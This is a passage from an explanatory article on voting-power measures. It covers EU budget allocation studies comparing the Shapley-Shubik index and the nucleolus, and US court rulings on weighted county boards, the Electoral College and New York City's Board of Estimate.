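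Shares of the money do not always match shares of the votes either. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* considers a body whose members have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, with a threshold of 5. The smallest member's vote is needed only in a coalition with both two-vote members, so nobody competes for it. Even if members' chances of proposing are proportional to their votes, the smallest member has 12.5 per cent of the votes but an expected 7 per cent of the money.

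Montero proves that gains can be proportional to weights only if some mix of the winning coalitions with the least total weight includes every member equally often. This condition held for 69 per cent of 378 governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001, but it fails for most of the sets of weights the EU Council has used.

### Who gets the EU budget?

Nobody can observe power directly, but Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, tested whether power indices explain how much of the EU budget each country receives. The rival explanation is need, since the EU spends most of its money on farming and poorer regions. Using data for 1976 to 2001, they attributed at least 60 per cent of spending to power, and as much as 90 per cent when they used indices that allow governments with similar preferences to vote together.

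In *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz extended the data to 2012, which gave them 575 observations, each of one country in one year. They explained each country's share of spending by its power, its share of EU farm output and its income relative to the EU average. They compared the Shapley-Shubik index with the nucleolus.

| | Shapley-Shubik | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
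| Simple regression: effect of one extra point of power on budget share | 0.55 points | 0.22 points |
| Simple regression: effect of one extra point of farm output | 0.35 points | 0.50 points |
| Variation explained (adjusted R²) | 88% | 84% |
| Variation explained, allowing for enlargements | 88% | 87% |
| Refined model: effect of one extra point of power | 0.43 points | 0.16 points |

A gain of 0.55 percentage points in the share of the 2013 budget, which was about €148 billion, would be worth roughly €800 million a year. The refined model suits data that are shares and accounts for countries joining at different times. In both models, power matters much less when measured by the nucleolus, and Zaporozhets and colleagues conclude that Kauppi and Widgrén overestimated the role of power.

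The Shapley-Shubik index fitted best in the simple regressions. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus because it did slightly better in the refined model once they adjusted for Britain's budget rebate. In the other refined models the two were practically tied. The study is weak support for the nucleolus, although Napel cites it for that purpose. Under the nucleolus, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg had no power from 1973 to 1980, yet each of them received money.

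The Banzhaf index explained about as much of the variation as the other two, but many of the other variables then lost statistical significance. This is only weak evidence against the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which is not meant for dividing a prize. Raw voting weights did worse than the power indices, which counts against the idea that money is simply distributed according to votes.

Power may also be a proxy for size. Large countries have more power, but they also have more regions, roads and universities that qualify for EU money, and the regressions do not include population. The power figures changed only six times in 37 years, so the 575 observations contain less information than 575 independent ones would. Governments also agree the multi-year ceilings on spending unanimously, so they all have the same power in that decision.

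A change in the voting rule would make it easier to separate the effect of power from that of size, because it can shift power quickly while populations change slowly. The largest such change came in November 2014, when the present rule replaced the Nice weights. On Napel and Widgrén's figures, it raised Germany's Shapley-Shubik index from 8.7 to 15.5 per cent and cut Bulgaria's from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent. The budget data of Zaporozhets and colleagues end two years earlier, so they do not cover this change.

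## What have American courts made of the measure?

In the early 1960s, the US Supreme Court's rulings on equal votes created a problem for New York's county governments. Most counties had a board of supervisors with one member from each town, regardless of population. In Washington County, the largest town had 11,012 inhabitants and the smallest 426. Walther (1976) reports in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value* that at least 22 of the 57 counties outside New York City adopted weighted voting. Judges then had to decide whether votes that matched the population on paper also satisfied the law.

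### Nassau County

Banzhaf's best-known example of a flawed weighted board is from Nassau County, on Long Island. The weights usually quoted are 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1, with a threshold of 16. Any two of the three largest members have at least 16 votes and can pass a proposal. If only one of the three votes yes, the proposal fails because the total is at most 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14. The other three members are therefore null players, although they hold five of the 30 votes. Each large member has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of one half.

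New weights still left three municipalities without voting power. Charo (1985), in *Designing Mathematical Models to Describe One-Person, One-Vote Compliance by Unique Governmental Structures*, reproduces Banzhaf's table for 1964, when the votes were 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2. A majority was 58 votes. Any two of the three largest members could still reach it, but one of them and the three smaller members together could not. North Hempstead therefore had no voting power, despite its 21 votes and 213,225 inhabitants. The three municipalities without power had about a fifth of the county's people.

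### New York adopts the standard

Washington and Saratoga counties proposed their own weighted plans after residents sued them. Washington's plan would have given each town one vote per 279 inhabitants and let no supervisor cast more than 15 votes, so Kingsbury, the largest town, would have had three supervisors with 13 votes each.

In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected both plans and adopted Banzhaf's view of voting power. The court gave two examples of an invalid plan. In one, a legislator representing 60 per cent of the people casts 60 per cent of the votes and so has all the power under simple majority. In the other, a legislator representing 5 per cent of the people can never cast a decisive vote. The judges held that, ideally, each member's opportunities to cast a decisive vote should be proportional to the population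 that member represents.

The court distinguished this mathematical power from influence. A legislator may sway colleagues through expertise, wealth or a reputation for honesty, and the constitution does not require legislators to have equal influence of this kind. Evidence of how a plan had worked in practice was therefore irrelevant. The counties had to supply computer analyses showing that their plans were valid. Neither had done so, so the court gave them 60 days to submit new plans.

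Judge Breitel dissented. He did not dispute that weighted votes could give large towns too much power, but thought a plan's challengers should have to prove it. He feared the alternatives were worse, since a county would need either a very large board or districts that absorbed small towns into larger groups.

### Adjusting the weights

To meet the standard, a county had to solve the inverse problem, adjusting the weights or the threshold until each supervisor's share of the swings was close to their town's share of the population.

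Schoharie County's 1975 weights, which Walther lists, show this kind of correction. Cobleskill had 19.6 per cent of the population and received 17.4 per cent of the votes, which gave it about 19 per cent of the power by a bell-curve estimate. Blenheim, the smallest town, had 1.1 per cent of the population and received 1.2 per cent of the votes.

Nassau changed its threshold as well, and the Court of Appeals approved the county's new plan in *Franklin v. Krause* (1973). The table uses Charo's figures for votes and population, with the swings recalculated. Each supervisor can have at most 32 swings.

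| Municipality | Population | Votes | Swings, threshold 66 | Swings, threshold 71 | Share of power, threshold 71 | Same, if Hempstead votes as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 56.6% | 35 + 35 | 16 + 16 | 15 + 15 | 55.6% | 78.9% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.0% | 32 | 16 | 11 | 20.4% | 5.3% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 23 | 0 | 7 | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.3% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
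| Glen Cove | 1.8% | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5.6% | 5.3% |

With an ordinary majority of 66 out of 130 votes, the three smallest municipalities would again have had no voting power. Raising the threshold to 71 gave all three some power and brought most municipalities' shares of power close to their shares of the population.

The last column shows the weakness of the plan. Charo cites an objection by Grofman and Scarrow that Hempstead's two supervisors invariably voted together, since they came from the same town and the same party. A bloc of 70 votes needs only one partner, however small, to reach 71. Oyster Bay, with 23 per cent of the county's people, would then have no more power than Glen Cove. (Grofman and Scarrow put Hempstead's share at 88.9 per cent, which does not follow from these weights.)

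When Hempstead's two supervisors vote as a bloc, their combined absolute power stays the same, as it does for any bloc of two. Their combined share rises only because everybody else loses power. A test based only on the two supervisors' separate shares cannot detect this.

The New York standard also used only half of Banzhaf's theory. It required a supervisor's power to be proportional to the town's population rather than its square root, so under random voting the citizens of larger towns had more indirect power.

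Walther thought the courts wanted equal power for every citizen and designed square-root schemes for four counties. But these schemes raised another of the courts' concerns, that supervisors representing a minority of the population could pass a measure. Supervisors representing 36 per cent could do so under the scheme for Saratoga, and about 42 per cent under those for Schoharie and Fulton.

Other judges objected to weighted voting for reasons unrelated to swings. In 1966 a New York trial judge asked whether a legislator with nine times as many votes as another could also make nine times as many speeches and telephone calls. Legislators also sit on committees and help constituents, and no choice of weights divides that work fairly.

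### One man, 3.312 votes

Banzhaf had submitted a brief in the Iannucci case and expected other courts to follow New York's lead. In 1968 he applied the method to the Electoral College, which elects the US president, and this made it known well beyond the county boards. The title of his paper, "One Man, 3.312 Votes", compares a citizen of New York State with one of the District of Columbia.

Each state has as many electors as members of Congress, and nearly all states give every elector to the candidate who wins the state. Banzhaf treated this as two-tier voting. He used a computer to calculate how often each state would be pivotal, then divided the result by the square root of the state's population.

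New York had 74 times as many people as Alaska, so a New Yorker was about a ninth as likely as an Alaskan to decide the result in their own state. But New York had 43 electoral votes to Alaska's three, which made it about 15.5 times as likely to be pivotal, slightly more than the ratio of their electoral votes. A New Yorker therefore had about 1.8 times an Alaskan's voting power. The District of Columbia also had three electoral votes but over three times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen there.

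Banzhaf's analysis contradicted the common view that the Electoral College favoured small states because they have more electors per inhabitant. He found that citizens of 32 states and the District of Columbia had less power than the average, and blamed the custom of giving all of a state's electors to one candidate. He calculated that if states instead divided their electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, an Alaskan would have 5.2 times the power of a Californian. Only a direct national election would give all citizens equal power.

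Banzhaf cited the money and time that candidates spent in large states as partial confirmation. Most of the large states' advantage disappears when later election data are used, because his figure depends on the square-root step.

### The Supreme Court declines

Three years later that step came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971). Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, elected 23 members of Indiana's legislature at large, and Lake County elected 16. A Lake County resident argued that Marion's voters had too much power even though the seats roughly followed population. By the square-root law, a county with 23 seats gives each voter about a fifth more power than one with 16.

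The justices explained the argument with districts of three and nine voters. A voter is decisive half the time in the smaller district and about 27 per cent of the time in the larger, so the larger district deserves two representatives, not three. The justices did not dispute the arithmetic but said that the position "remains a theoretical one". It left out party, race and past voting, and nobody had shown that Marion's voters really had more power.

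The plaintiffs also argued that Marion's legislators gained power by voting as a bloc. The court replied that legislators from separate districts could do the same, and that nothing showed any vote in the legislature would have gone differently.

In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan tested how much the result depended on assuming that each voter chooses by coin toss. With 300,000 voters, the model gives each a 0.00146 chance of being decisive. That chance falls by a factor of about a million if the electorate leans to one side by half a per cent, and by a factor of about 10²⁰ if 15,000 voters are committed to one candidate and 10,000 to the other. The population differences that the court was trying to limit looked trivial by comparison.

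Harlan's figures assume that the electorate's exact lean is known. If it isn't, the chance that one vote decides the election is far less sensitive to that lean. It is harder to answer his criticism that his colleagues had insisted for years on equal "voting power" without saying what it was.

### New York City's Board of Estimate

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989) concerned the city's Board of Estimate, which controlled contracts and land use and shared control of the budget. The mayor, the comptroller and the president of the city council had two votes each. The presidents of the five boroughs had one each, although Brooklyn had 2.2 million people and Staten Island 350,000.

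This time the defendant relied on the measure, because it made the inequality look smaller. The city counted 552 swings, of which each borough president had 48 and each citywide official 104. (The court called these 552 voting combinations, but eight members can vote in only 256 ways.) The city divided each official's share by the square root of the number of people represented, then added up the results for the officials representing each citizen. By this calculation, citizens of Staten Island had 25.7 per cent more power than those of a borough of average size, and citizens of Brooklyn had 5.2 per cent less. The court gave the total deviation as 30.8 per cent.

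The justices refused to use this figure, for three reasons:

- They repeated that the method ignores partisanship, race and voting habits.
- They found that it did not describe how the board worked in practice.
- They held that the right to vote is "a value in itself". A citizen who has one representative is worse off than a neighbour with two, whatever the chance of deciding anything.

Evidence supported the second reason. According to Charo, 96.8 per cent of the board's 13,380 votes between February 1980 and March 1983 were unanimous. If members had voted by coin toss, fewer than 1 per cent would have been unanimous. In 111 of the 424 divided votes, the three citywide officials voted together, which gave them a majority whatever the borough presidents did.

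But the opinion acknowledges that the court's preferred method, which compares populations, also ignores how a board works. The justices defended it as the established way to secure districts of equal size. They accepted the figure of 78 per cent for the deviation and ruled the board unconstitutional. Justice Blackmun remarked that even 30.8 per cent would have been too much.

A federal appeals court upheld Nassau's weighted voting in 1984. After the *Morris* decision, however, a federal district court ruled the system unconstitutional in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993). A legislature of 19 members, each from a separate district, replaced the board in 1996.

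### The measure or the coin tosses?

The figures in *Morris* let us separate the two objections. We can describe the board by its members' votes or by their Banzhaf power, and we can assume that a citizen's chance of deciding an election falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the population or to the population itself. The table gives the total deviation for each combination. The last two columns differ only in whether they compare power per citizen or citizens per unit of power.

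| Board members' strength | Citizen's chance falls with | Deviation in power per citizen | Deviation in citizens per unit of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Population | 154% | 78% |
| Banzhaf power | Population | 147% | 76% |
| Votes | Square root | 33% | 27% |
| Banzhaf power | Square root | 31% | 26% |

Replacing votes with Banzhaf power makes little difference. The gap between the city's figure and the court's comes almost entirely from using the square root of population, which assumes that citizens vote at random. The justices were right to be sceptical of that assumption, and election data published since support them. Their traditional rule of equal population per representative also follows from the 1/n rule.

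Their objection to the calculation inside the board is weaker. Counting swings shows which members can change an outcome under a given set of weights. In Nassau it revealed null players that a comparison of votes with population had missed. The New York judges understood this when they set practical experience aside. The plaintiffs in *Whitcomb* failed partly because the court wanted proof of real effects, which a measure based only on the rules cannot provide.

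Whether members vote independently can matter on a small board. In Nassau, Hempstead had 56 per cent of the power if its supervisors voted independently and 79 per cent if they voted together. A court could have required the county to repeat the calculation with the same measure, counting Hempstead's supervisors as one member.
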